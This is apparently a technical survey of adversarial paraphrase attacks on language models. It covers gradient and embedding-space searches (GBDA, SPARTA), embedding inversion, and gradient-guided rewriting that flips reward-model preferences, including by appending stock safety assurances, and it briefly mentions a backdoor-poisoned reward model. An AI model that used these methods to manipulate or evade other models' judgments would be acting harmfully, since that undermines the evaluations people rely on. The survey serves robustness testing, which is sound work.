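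The search minimises a loss with three terms. The first penalises text that the classifier still labels correctly, until a wrong label leads by a set amount. The second is the negative log-probability that a separate language model assigns to the text, which favours fluent wording. The third measures how much the meaning has changed by comparing the words of the original and altered texts in context. After 100 steps, Guo and colleagues draw up to 100 complete texts from the learned probabilities and stop at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. Because they test real text, any failure they report still occurs after the conversion from embeddings.

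The attack cut BERT's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%, and the altered stories had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals. Much of the output's readability came from the fluency term. Without it, a story about Turkey and the European Union contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations", but with it the story used ordinary words.

But fluent text can still differ in meaning from the original. With the fluency term, Turkey's accession talks became talks with Barcelona, and a report on the number of personal computers became one on "personal consumers". In another test, a model had to decide whether a second sentence contradicted the first. GBDA changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the model stopped reporting a contradiction, which is arguably the right answer for the new sentence. Guo and colleagues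 applied no further filter for meaning, so their count of successful attacks includes cases like these, where the model may have made no mistake.

GBDA also can't change the number of tokens in a sentence, because it only replaces them. It can't shorten "Could you tell me the capital of France?" to "France's capital?", for instance. A smaller problem is that the chosen tokens can form a word that the model's tokenizer would split differently. For example, "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail, but a tester should always convert the result to plain text and run it through the model again.

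### Decoding from a text autoencoder

A text autoencoder encodes a whole sentence as a single vector and can decode any such vector into a sentence, so its output can differ from the original in length and structure. A tester can perturb the vector slightly, decode it and give the new sentence to the target model. The decoder has learned to produce fluent text, so the typical fault is a well-formed sentence with the wrong meaning.

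Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CAT-Gen*, show how far the meaning can drift. An earlier attack that searched a latent space turned "two friends waiting for a family together" into "the two workers are married". CAT-Gen changes the product category of a review, which shouldn't affect whether the review is positive, and its results stay much closer to the original. But when it moved a complaint from books to kitchenware, "lacking in good directions" became "covered in good directions". The classifier changed its label from negative to positive, which is hard to call an error because the meaning of the phrase had changed too.

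Xu and colleagues built the attack into the autoencoder. They connected its decoder to a sentiment classifier, using the same noisy softmax as GBDA so that gradients could pass from the classifier back through the generated words. They trained the autoencoder to reproduce each review while making the classifier mislabel the result. The attack is grey-box because it needs the classifier's gradients only during training. The trained autoencoder produced a variant in 0.03 seconds, compared with one second for TextFooler.

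The training objective rewards any change of label, and the easiest way to change the label of a review is to change its sentiment. In an early version, two annotators found that only 12% of a small sample clearly kept the original sentiment, and they couldn't judge 80%. Three changes raised the first figure to 68%:

- The researchers aimed for variants near the decision boundary instead of confident wrong labels, which gave 46%.
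- They replaced the word embeddings with ones adjusted to separate antonyms such as "cheap" and "pricey", which gave 64%.
- They copied most words directly from the original and let the decoder rewrite only the most influential ones, which gave 68%.

The last change also made the method more like a word-swapping attack. For example, the method turned "avoid when looking into a home" into "canceling when looking into a home", which keeps the complaint but isn't something anyone would write.

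SONAR, a later and much larger autoencoder, represents sentences from many languages as 768 numbers each. Its developers started from a translation model and trained it to translate, to reconstruct sentences from damaged copies and to give a sentence and its translations similar embeddings. Since a translation changes the words but keeps the meaning, this training should make nearby points decode to sentences with similar meanings. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes a successor that covers more languages and has a decoder fine-tuned for its new embedding space.

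Zinkovich and colleagues measured how well SONAR reproduces the kind of requests they wanted to test. They used BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that reaches 100 when two texts are identical. SONAR scored 72, and two other autoencoders scored 22 and 2. SONAR therefore rewords some sentences even when their embeddings are not perturbed. A tester should decode the unperturbed embedding first, because the search did not cause any failure that occurs on that text.

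They also found that one of SONAR's 768 numbers mostly reflects the length of the text, with a correlation of −0.96. A much shorter paraphrase can therefore lie far from the original just because it is shorter, and a limit on distance would make the search less likely to find it. Groups of paraphrases were also harder to tell apart when the sentences were long.

### Recovering text from a sentence embedding

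Many sentence embedding models, including most that could serve as the reference model, have no decoder. Privacy researchers have built methods to recover text from these models' embeddings, mainly to show that storing embeddings can expose the documents they came from. A tester could use the same methods to turn a perturbed sentence embedding into text.

The best known method is Vec2Text, which repeatedly corrects a guess at the text. One model makes the first guess, and the embedding model encodes it. A second model then writes a new guess using the target embedding, the previous guess, that guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The encoding and correction steps then repeat. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original results on passages of 32 tokens. The first guess was never exactly right, but after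 50 rounds, with several candidates kept at each round, 94% of passages matched exactly. With a different embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, 8% matched exactly.

Recovery is less exact with fewer rounds. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, allowed only five rounds and kept one candidate at a time. From the embeddings of a current commercial model, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. Most of the rest scored as close in meaning on an automatic measure, which doesn't establish whether details such as numbers survived. They had to train a new pair of models for each embedding model, which took one to three days on five graphics processors.

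These results concern embeddings of real sentences, and a perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any real sentence exactly. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added random noise to embeddings, and Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 63 to 13. The noise had a length of about 0.28, roughly the distance between a sentence and its closest paraphrases in the FinBERT test, although the embedding models differ. Vec2Text corrects its guess to reduce the remaining difference from the target embedding, but part of that difference is noise that no sentence can match.

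Training Vec2Text on noisy embeddings raised the score only to 19. Wang, Cui and colleagues raised it to 49 by first passing the embedding through a network that removes noise. However, a high score means that the original sentence was recovered, whereas a tester wants a different sentence that keeps the effect of the perturbation. The network may remove that effect along with the noise. The output would then be close to the original wording, just as when a perturbed token is mapped back to the original token.

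Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, present ZSinvert, a method that needs no new training for each embedding model. It has a language model propose likely next words and keeps the 30 partial sentences whose embeddings are closest to the target. It then repeats the search, instructing the language model to write something similar to the best result, and a correction model combines the candidates. The same amount of noise hardly affected the results, but noise ten times as strong did affect them.

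ZSinvert recovers meaning better than wording. It turned a passage on the cost of removing a 45-foot tree into "with a price tag of around $450 for a 45 - foot tree". In Wang, Cui and colleagues' tests, its texts reached an embedding similarity of 0.86 to 0.96 with a BLEU score of only 1. Failing to recover the wording is a weakness in a privacy attack, but it could help a tester who wants the same request in different words. However, many of the texts are not good paraphrases. A rule against using a phone while driving in a school zone came back as a statement that "a school zone prohibition is required". The output is also often ungrammatical before correction.

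All these methods start from a sentence embedding, so they can't directly decode a perturbation of the target model's input embeddings, which has a separate vector for each token. The tester has to search the sentence embedding space instead and check each decoded sentence on the target model.

### How SPARTA searches

SPARTA, the attack by Zinkovich and colleagues, decodes every candidate into a sentence during the search and scores only that sentence, so it doesn't have to convert a finished perturbation into text. The target models mark areas of pictures, so the researchers measure failure by the overlap between the marked area and the correct one. They divide the area the two share by the total area the two cover together, which gives 1 for a perfect answer and 0 when the areas don't overlap.

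The search begins by encoding the request with SONAR, which gives a list of 768 numbers, z₀. It then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Draw 32 random points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Its centre, μ, starts at z₀, and each of the 768 numbers has its own spread, σ.
2. Decode each point into a sentence with SONAR.
3. Give each sentence to the target model with the picture, and calculate the reward, R, which is the overlap with a minus sign. A worse answer therefore earns a higher reward.
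4. Shift the distribution towards the points that earned high rewards.
5. Decode the new centre and save the sentence as a candidate.

SPARTA needs no gradient from the target model because step 4 estimates a useful direction from the model's outputs alone. In the two-number example, the search might try four points, each 0.1 away from (1.0, 0.5), to find a direction that lowers the classifier's score.

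| Shift | Score | Improvement over the average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.56 | −0.06 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| (0, −0.1) | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Multiplying each shift by its improvement and adding the results gives (−0.012, −0.016). This vector points in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), exactly opposite to the gradient of (0.6, 0.8), although the calculation used only four scores.

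In 768 dimensions the estimate is far rougher. If the score were linear and every number had the same spread, 32 random points would give a direction with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to the true one. The search makes up for this by repeating the estimate many times. Sampling also helps because decoded text changes in jumps. Two nearby points may decode to the same sentence and so earn the same reward, but the average reward over a distribution changes smoothly as its centre moves. The spread must be wide enough for the 32 points to produce different sentences, because identical rewards give no direction.

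SPARTA adjusts the distribution with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that prevents any single update from being too large. A small network, V, learns to predict the reward. The difference between the real and predicted rewards, rescaled across the 32 points, is called the advantage, A. PPO also calculates a ratio, ρ, which is how likely the new distribution is to produce a point, divided by how likely the old one was. Each point then contributes

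l = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good point has an advantage of 1 and the update makes it 1.5 times as likely, it contributes only 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from pushing the distribution further towards it.

The complete loss, with the weights that the researchers chose, is

loss = −2 × mean(l) + mean((R − V)²) + 50,000 × ‖μ − z₀‖²

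The first term favours sentences that the target handles badly, and the second trains the network that predicts rewards. The third is the similarity penalty, which grows with the square of the distance from the original request. The penalty is 5 when the centre moves by 0.01 and 20 when it moves by 0.02.

This penalty discourages distance from the original but doesn't set a fixed limit on how far the meaning can change. SONAR is both the reference model and the decoder, with the usual risk that it places two different requests close together. Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that the search doesn't guarantee valid paraphrases and that some read unnaturally, so they check the saved candidates for meaning and grammar afterwards and keep the most damaging one that passes.

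### Results against other attacks

The researchers compared SPARTA with three other attacks on two sets of 300 requests, LLMSeg-40k and ReasonSeg. The first was GBDA, adapted to the new task. The second used the language model Qwen3-32B to write a single paraphrase. The third, PAIR, used the same model to revise its paraphrase repeatedly, with feedback on the target's performance.

The table gives the mean success rate. An attack succeeds on a request if an accepted paraphrase lowers the overlap by at least a certain percentage, and the mean is the average success rate over all possible percentages. A score of 26.6 therefore doesn't mean that 26.6% of requests failed.

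| Target model | Requests | SPARTA | Single paraphrase | PAIR | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | LLMSeg-40k | 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| LISA-7B | ReasonSeg | 25.8 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 6.8 |
| LISA-explanatory-7B | ReasonSeg | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 2.8 |
| LISA++-7B | ReasonSeg | 15.4 | 9.7 | 21.1 | 2.5 |

SPARTA had the highest mean in ten of the 12 combinations of target model and request set, and PAIR had the highest in the last two rows. The first of PAIR's two leads is doubtful, because SPARTA lowered the overlap by at least 10% on more requests (26.9% against 23.2%). On LISA++, PAIR did better on both measures, but SPARTA did better against the same model on the other set of requests, by 16.2 to 8.8. Neither method is reliably better for a new target.

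The attacks had unequal budgets. SPARTA tried 32 sentences on the target in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 3,200 per request, plus the saved candidates. PAIR had ten rounds, and the plain language model had one attempt. GBDA ran for 400 gradient steps. Zinkovich and colleagues write that they chose ten rounds of PAIR to match SPARTA's iterations, but they list 100 iterations for SPARTA in their settings.

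More attempts find more failures, even without a search. On LISA-7B and LLMSeg-40k, a single paraphrase lowered the overlap by at least 10% for 25.1% of requests, and SPARTA did so for 42.4%. If every request had the same 25.1% chance of failing on each attempt, trying two independent paraphrases would find failures for about 44% of requests. Some requests are much more fragile than others, so matching SPARTA would take more than two paraphrases, but probably far fewer than SPARTA's 3,200 attempts. The comparison shows that SPARTA finds many failures, but not that it finds more than ordinary paraphrasing would with the same number of attempts. To measure what the search adds, a tester could also decode 3,200 random points around the original without moving the centre.

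### Why GBDA did so badly

GBDA had the most information about the target, since it could use the model's gradients, yet it scored lowest in every comparison. Poor settings are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers tried many combinations on separate requests. This search took 31 hours on 24 graphics processors.

A stricter definition of success probably accounts for much of the fall from its original results. Guo and colleagues counted any sampled text that the classifier got wrong as a success. Here the text also had to pass as a grammatical paraphrase, which rules out changes such as "computers" to "consumers". The tasks also differ, so the two sets of results don't show exactly how much of the fall is due to the paraphrase requirement.

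The low score also doesn't show that gradients are useless when the text has to read well. Unlike SPARTA, GBDA uses gradients and can only replace tokens. SPARTA's advantage may come entirely from the second difference, since it searches a space in which one step can reword a whole sentence.

A fairer test of gradients would use them in SONAR's space. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) shows that part of this is possible by training a language model to predict sentence embeddings, passing gradients back through SONAR's unchanged decoder. That training relies on knowing the correct next sentence, but a search for new wordings has no such sentence. A tester could instead connect the decoder to the target with a noisy softmax, as Xu and colleagues did with their smaller autoencoder. The decoder and target would need a shared vocabulary or some way to translate between their tokens.

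## Having a language model write the variants under guidance

A search can also use a language model, the rewriter, to write the variants. The rewriter rephrases the text around the words with the largest gradients, and the tester runs the result through the target again. Every candidate is ordinary text, so the tester doesn't have to decode a perturbed embedding.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies this idea to reward models. If a reward model prefers the worse of two responses because of their phrasing, that mistake can pass into every model trained with it.

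### Rewriting at the most influential words

Each test case has a request and two responses, one of which human annotators preferred. Many of the cases come from Anthropic HH, a public collection of such comparisons, and the study uses 2,312 pairs from its test set on harmlessness. It keeps only the pairs for which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. The gap between the two scores is the margin, and the search tries to close it:

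1. Score both responses, and stop if the preferred one no longer scores higher.
2. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of the gap with respect to the embedding of each token in the two responses.
3. Calculate the length of each token's gradient, and pick the five tokens in each response with the longest ones.
4. Ask GPT-4o to rewrite each response at those positions without changing its meaning, for instance by using synonyms.
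5. Repeat with the new text, for up to 15 rounds.

The request never changes, so this tests sensitivity to the wording of responses. The same loop would work on requests to a chatbot if a refusal score replaced the gap.

The loop uses the length of each token's gradient but not its direction. Suppose two tokens have the gradients (3, −4) and (0.3, 0.4), with lengths of 5 and 0.5. The loop picks the first token and gives GPT-4o only its position. The gradient also shows that the gap would narrow if the first number in the token's embedding fell and the second rose, but GPT-4o doesn't receive this information. A synonym may therefore widen the gap, and the loop keeps the rewrite either way. Each round also starts from the previous rewrite instead of the original, so small changes of meaning can add up.

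### The alcohol example

In one example from the study, a user writes that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The preferred response suggests that the user may be drinking to cope with stress, and recommends deep breathing or mindfulness instead. The other response begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" and asks how the user feels without alcohol.

After the rewriting, the preferred response opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding", but it still recommends breathing exercises and mindfulness. The other response begins "It's good to hear you're finding enjoyment in your alcohol consumption" and asks about days when the user chooses not to drink. The reward model now scores this second response higher.

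Most people would probably still prefer the first response, because it offers the same advice as before. But a careful reader might mark it down because its tone is now rather breezy for a conversation about heavy drinking. A tester who wants to count this as a failure should decide beforehand that tone doesn't matter. The example also shows how far "local" edits can go, since they changed almost every phrase in both responses.

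### How often the search succeeded

The loop reversed 586 of the preferences that the reward model Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B initially got right on Anthropic HH, or 41.0% of them. The rates for three other reward models ranged from 30.7% to 53.2%.

The study defines a rewording as valid if people would still prefer the same response, but it reports no check of whether they did. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the meaning, but nothing in the loop tested whether it did. The true failure rate for this search is therefore at most 41.0%, and could be much lower.

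Many of the original preferences were also uncertain. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the annotators on only 61.9% of the pairs before any rewriting, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the simplifying assumption that it either recognised the better response or guessed, about six in ten of its correct preferences would have been lucky guesses. Some of the disagreement probably comes from pairs on which people would disagree too. Reversing an uncertain preference reveals much less than reversing a clear one.

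### What the flipped pairs revealed

The researchers then looked for traces of the flips inside the reward models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a list of features (16,384 in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They averaged the features over each response, took the difference between the two averages, and trained a small classifier on that difference to tell flipped pairs from normal ones.

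For Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic HH, this classifier was right 94.6% of the time. The same kind of classifier using raw hidden states was right 50.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The raw hidden states must contain the information, since the autoencoder calculates its features from them. But the autoencoder does this for each token separately, before the averaging, so a feature that is active on just one or two words can still show up in the average. Averaging the raw hidden states first probably hides such features.

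The classifier may be detecting GPT-4o's style as well as instability, because the normal pairs were original texts that GPT-4o hadn't rewritten. The accuracy of the classifier trained on GPT-4o's rewrites fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewriting, so only some of the signal carried over to another rewriter. A better control would include pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten without reversing the preference.

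Repairing the flips was harder than detecting them. The researchers trained a correction that adjusts each score according to the sparse features, aiming to restore the original preference in flipped pairs and leave normal pairs unchanged. It repaired only 20.5% of the flips caused by paraphrasing, compared with 81.3% of the flips they caused by appending a stock warning that the preferred response may be harmful and a stock assurance that the other one is safe. A stock phrase has much the same effect each time, while paraphrases change different words in each response.

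The correction for paraphrases also reversed 6.2% of the normal preferences that had been right. At these rates, it would do more good than harm only if flips made up over 23% of the pairs, ignoring pairs the model originally got wrong. Accuracy on a broader benchmark, RewardBench 2, did not fall.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether the researchers had found the cause of the paraphrase flips. Using a reward model that other researchers had deliberately poisoned with a hidden trigger, they suppressed the 200 features whose activity rose most after rewriting, and compared this with suppressing 200 random features. Suppressing the chosen features repaired 35.4% of the paraphrase flips, and suppressing the random ones repaired 34.8%. For appended phrases, the figures were 50.4% and 27.0%. Random suppression may have worked so well on paraphrases because the loop stops at the first flip.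 This leaves many pairs just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push some of them back.

### Selecting paraphrases by embedding similarity

Aysun Can Türetken and Markus Leippold guide the choice of paraphrases without using gradients. They attack FinBERT and FinGPT, two models that label financial sentiment. Can Türetken's master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), presents the method as an alternative to slow gradient searches and to training a special attack model. Leippold and Turetken's *Battle of Transformers* (2024) reports that the method changed the labels of many sentences in three public datasets. The *Journal of Banking and Finance* published the work in 2026.

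A review of the published version by the newsletter writer tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, sets out the steps. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence. It also serves as the reference model, and each paraphrase receives the score

ratio = similarity to the original in the reference model / similarity to the original in the target

GPT-4o then checks that the best candidates keep the original sentiment, and the attack tries the top three. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari described this attack geometrically, in terms of two models.

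A paraphrase whose similarity to the original is 0.95 in the reference model and 0.90 in the target has a ratio of 1.06. One with similarities of 0.92 and 0.60 has a ratio of 1.53 and ranks higher, because it is close to the original in the reference model but far from it in the target. A text with similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 would rank highest, with a ratio of 2, although 0.60 suggests that its meaning has changed. The ratio therefore can't replace a meaning budget. The check on sentiment may be enough for a sentiment classifier, but most other tasks would need a stricter one.

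The attack changed FinBERT's label for 30% of the sentences in Financial PhraseBank, which FinBERT had trained on, and for 54% and 50% in two other collections. FinGPT's label changed for 22% of the sentences in Financial PhraseBank and for just over 40% in the others. For example, paraphrasing "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" as "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" can change the label from positive to neutral. The paraphrase omits the percentage, but a reader can work it out from the two amounts.

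Other failures follow a clearer pattern. FinBERT labels a sentence positive if it says a company's loss "narrowed", but negative if it says the loss "fell". It also reacts to the word "fall" in a forecast that sales will "fall between" two amounts, even though the forecast isn't about a decline.

tommijohnsen calls the attack black-box, while Leippold and Turetken call it white-box. White-box is closer, because the ratio needs the target's embeddings, which the provider of a closed model usually doesn't reveal. To produce those embeddings, the target has to process all 25 paraphrases, so the tester could read off all 25 labels at little extra cost. The ratio mainly saves checks of meaning. Picking three paraphrases at random would be a simple way to measure how much it helps.

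In *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, Cioboata and Bildea (2026) had language models reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing a key term with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss", and leaving the rest alone. By their count, FinBERT failed on 90.85% of suitable sentences, often because it kept its original label, even though it can change its label when only the wording changes.

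### Training the rewriter on the target's failures

A tester can also train the rewriter to produce paraphrases that make the target fail. The training needs only the target's outputs, but the rewriter may learn to exploit gaps in the checks on meaning. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) rewarded a paraphrasing model for lowering a sentiment classifier's confidence if the paraphrase passed automatic checks of meaning and grammar. The model learned to soften sentences by adding "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end, and the researchers had to ban such phrases. One successful paraphrase was "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59", although the original gave the earlier figure as 59.9 million.

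*Hallucination-R1* trains its rewriter in two stages. The rewriter and the target are both versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and the larger DeepSeek-V3 acts as judge. The training set contains about 7,000 factual questions that the target answers correctly in their original wording.

In the first stage, a paraphrase earns one point if the judge accepts it as equivalent to the original, and up to one more for differing from the other paraphrases of the same question. The second stage adds one point if the target's answer is only loosely right and two if it is wrong. In that stage, a paraphrase's total reward is zero if the judge rejects it or if the target still answers correctly. A faithful and unusual paraphrase that causes a wrong answer can earn up to four points. The training algorithm samples several paraphrases of each question and makes those with above-average rewards more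 likely.

The table compares this rewriter with others on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The target is Qwen2.5-7B, and the failure rates cover the 323 questions that it answered correctly in the original wording. A failure counts only if the judge accepted the paraphrase. The last column roughly estimates the failure rate among accepted paraphrases by dividing the failure rate for one paraphrase by the acceptance rate. The estimate is rough because the acceptance rate covers all the questions, not just those 323.

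| Rewriter | Paraphrases accepted | Questions failed with one paraphrase | Questions failed with any of five | Errors per accepted paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | 72.1% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, first stage only | 80.4% | 38.7% | 75.9% | 48% |
| Hallucination-R1 (3B), both stages | 87.5% | 45.5% | 85.8% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 93.2% | 41.8% | 79.3% | 45% |
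| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 97.7% | 50.8% | 84.5% | 52% |

Training raised the failure rate for one paraphrase by about 15 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted more paraphrases. If only the acceptance rate had changed, the failure rate would have risen from 30% to about 41%. The accepted paraphrases became only slightly more damaging.

DeepSeek-V3, prompted but not trained for the task, caused more failures than the trained rewriter with one paraphrase and almost as many with five. It also judged its own paraphrases, which may have inflated its result. The trained rewriter's acceptance rate is better supported. Two other judge models accepted 84% and 86% of its paraphrases, and human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. Training therefore brought a small model up to about the level of a much larger one. This reduces the compute needed for testing, but it is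 little evidence that learning from the target's failures uncovers weaknesses that a good prompt would miss.

The trained rewriter also caused errors in models not used in its training. Of the TruthfulQA questions GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, it failed on 6.2% when given one paraphrase and on 14.6% when given five, counting a failure on any of them. These paraphrases may be harder than the wordings people normally use, because the rewriter is prompted to use confusing styles, with double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language as suggestions.

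The paraphrases were also useful as training data. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them, with the correct answers, raised the share of SimpleQuestions questions it answered correctly in every accepted wording from 6.1% to 16.9%. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%, so the model had become more consistent without appearing to learn new facts.

### What the gradients add

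The reward-model study doesn't compare its loop with one that picks words at random, so it is unclear whether gradients helped. As with SPARTA, the number of attempts could account for much of the success. Suppose that, without any guidance, each round changes the gap between the two scores by a random amount that averages zero, and the gap starts at two standard deviations of such a change. One round would reverse the preference about 2% of the time. With 15 rounds and a check after each, about half of these pairs would flip at some point.

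Gradients could still make the search more efficient by showing which words are influential. Editing those words should move the score further, so the loop might need fewer rounds and fewer edits. But if the rewriter doesn't know the direction, a larger movement is as likely to widen the gap as to close it.

The closest existing comparison used guidance from a classifier's confidence instead of its gradients. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a paraphraser to lower a classifier's confidence in the correct label and compared it with one that had no such guidance. Adding the guided paraphraser's output to the classifier's training data led to higher accuracy than adding the unguided one's in nine of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset for which they report both, but the lead was less than a percentage point in eight of those nine. The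 comparison measures how useful the paraphrases were for training, not how many failures each paraphraser found.

The missing experiment would run the reward-model loop in four versions. GPT-4o would rewrite freely in the first, at random positions in the second, and at the positions with the largest gradients in the third. In the fourth, it would also receive a list of replacement words chosen using the gradient, as in HotFlip. All four would run for the same number of rounds, and people who didn't know which version had produced a pair would check that the original preference still held. If random positions worked as well as those chosen by gradient, testers could use the method on closed models. If only the fourth version did clearly better, the useful part of the gradient would be its direction, which the current loop doesn't use.

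## Checking that a variant means the same as the original

A decoded variant reveals a blind spot only if it means the same as the original. If the meaning has changed, the target may be right to respond differently. A search makes this problem worse because it keeps any variant that changes the target's behaviour, and changing the meaning is an easy way to do that.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates have changed in meaning, and the target changes its answer on 80% of those but on only 2% of the 950 faithful ones. That gives 40 false failures and 19 real ones, so about two-thirds of the apparent failures are false, even though 95% of the candidates are faithful.

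Ordinary paraphrases usually keep the original meaning. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), a study of small language models acting as agents, three people judged 328 reworded instructions, and 97.3% kept the original task. A tester can't assume the same rate for variants that a search picked because they caused failures.

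### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the variants a checker accepts that are valid. Recall is the share of all valid variants that it accepts. If a checker accepts 100 variants, of which 80 are valid, its precision is 80%. If there were 160 valid variants in total, its recall is 50%. Low precision produces false failures, and low recall hides real ones. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are:

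F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A checker's precision depends on the candidates it is given. Suppose a checker in the example above accepts every faithful candidate and rejects 90% of those whose meaning changed. It accepts 955 candidates, of which 950 are faithful, so its precision is 99.5%. But among the accepted candidates that changed the target's answer, 19 are faithful and 4 are not, so its precision is only 83%. Testers therefore need to measure precision on these apparent failures.

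### Similarity thresholds

The simplest check reuses the reference model's distance, but this misses many reversals of meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, replaced words in news stories with synonyms, antonyms or random words and measured the drop in sentence similarity. Similarity fell about equally for antonyms and synonyms. Even with up to ten words replaced by random common ones, it stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, while attacks often use similarity thresholds of about 0.85 or lower.

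They also examined 26,600 word replacements made by an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary database. Only 20% matched the sense of the original word. For instance, such an attack can replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it".

People may see a difference in meaning between two prompts even when their embeddings are very similar. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded instructions had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, but annotators rated them only 76 out of 100 for whether they set the same task.

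Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed how much a success rate can depend on such thresholds. They asked people whether altered texts preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28. One changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

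The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds, added a grammar checker, and ran TextFooler's search again.

| Texts | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
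| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because strict thresholds also reject good rewordings. Dropping just the rule on word similarity brought the success rate back up to between 53% and 87%. But changes of meaning clearly accounted for much of the original success.

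Chiang and Lee noticed that many of the attacks that survived the new rules only changed the form of a verb, often ungrammatically. When they deliberately broke an average of 4.37 verbs per news story, the grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors. The stricter similarity thresholds had favoured these changes, since different forms of the same word score as very similar. A search tends to find the weaknesses of any check it has to pass, so the final check should differ from the one used during the search.

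### Entailment models and rewrites that answer the request

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. "Some patients recovered" follows from "All patients recovered", but not the other way round, so the two don't mean the same thing. Testers therefore usually require entailment in both directions.

Two-way entailment checks work less well for questions, which are neither true nor false. Nguyen (2026), in *VWEN*, trained small models to paraphrase Vietnamese. Models trained on a collection with almost no questions turned 16% to 26% of questions into statements, and 60% to 68% of those statements passed a two-way entailment check. For example, a question about what restrictions a monarch faces became a statement that a monarch's power is restricted. Nguyen suggests also checking that the paraphrase of a question is still a question.

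Entailment models also make the opposite mistake of rejecting pairs they should accept. Nguyen reports that the model used to filter the training data was wrong about roughly half of the pairs for which it rejected entailment in both directions.

Rewriters can also carry out an instruction instead of rewording it. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase nearly 1,000 prompts and their responses. One prompt asked for an English translation of a German sentence, and the rewrite began "The train arrives in Frankfurt". A target model given this rewrite would have nothing to translate, and its changed response would look like a failure.

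The rewriter carried out the instruction instead of rewording it for fewer than 1% of the prompts, but a search rewrites each request many times. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of this error, 14% of requests would have at least one in 15 rounds. The tester can reduce the risk by telling the rewriter not to answer and by checking that each variant still contains a request.

### Language-model judges

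A language model can directly compare two requests, including questions, but its accuracy varies with the kind of rewording. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) tested language models and specialised classifiers on sentence pairs from ten domains, and none did well on every kind of paraphrase. The best prompt asked whether the two sentences were paraphrases, and had an average error of 20.9%. In some cases, putting the verb in the passive was enough to make the model answer wrongly under every prompt.

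Judges can also catch the changes that embeddings miss but do poorly on others. Nguyen's model, trained partly as a judge, correctly labelled every test pair in which a negation, number or name had changed. When the wording differed a lot and the meaning had changed too, it was right only 61% of the time. Judges also have more trouble with long sentences. Frank and Afli compared three judges' similarity scores with human ratings, and the average rank correlation fell from 0.83 for texts of under five words to 0.64 for those of 20 or more.

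High agreement between a judge and people can be misleading if nearly all the test pairs are valid. Romanou and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 94% of altered questions, but it had rejected only five of 2,400. A judge that accepted everything would have done about as well. Their test of paraphrases was more demanding because it included deliberately faulty ones, and on that test the judge and the annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.68.

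### How accurate SPARTA's judge was

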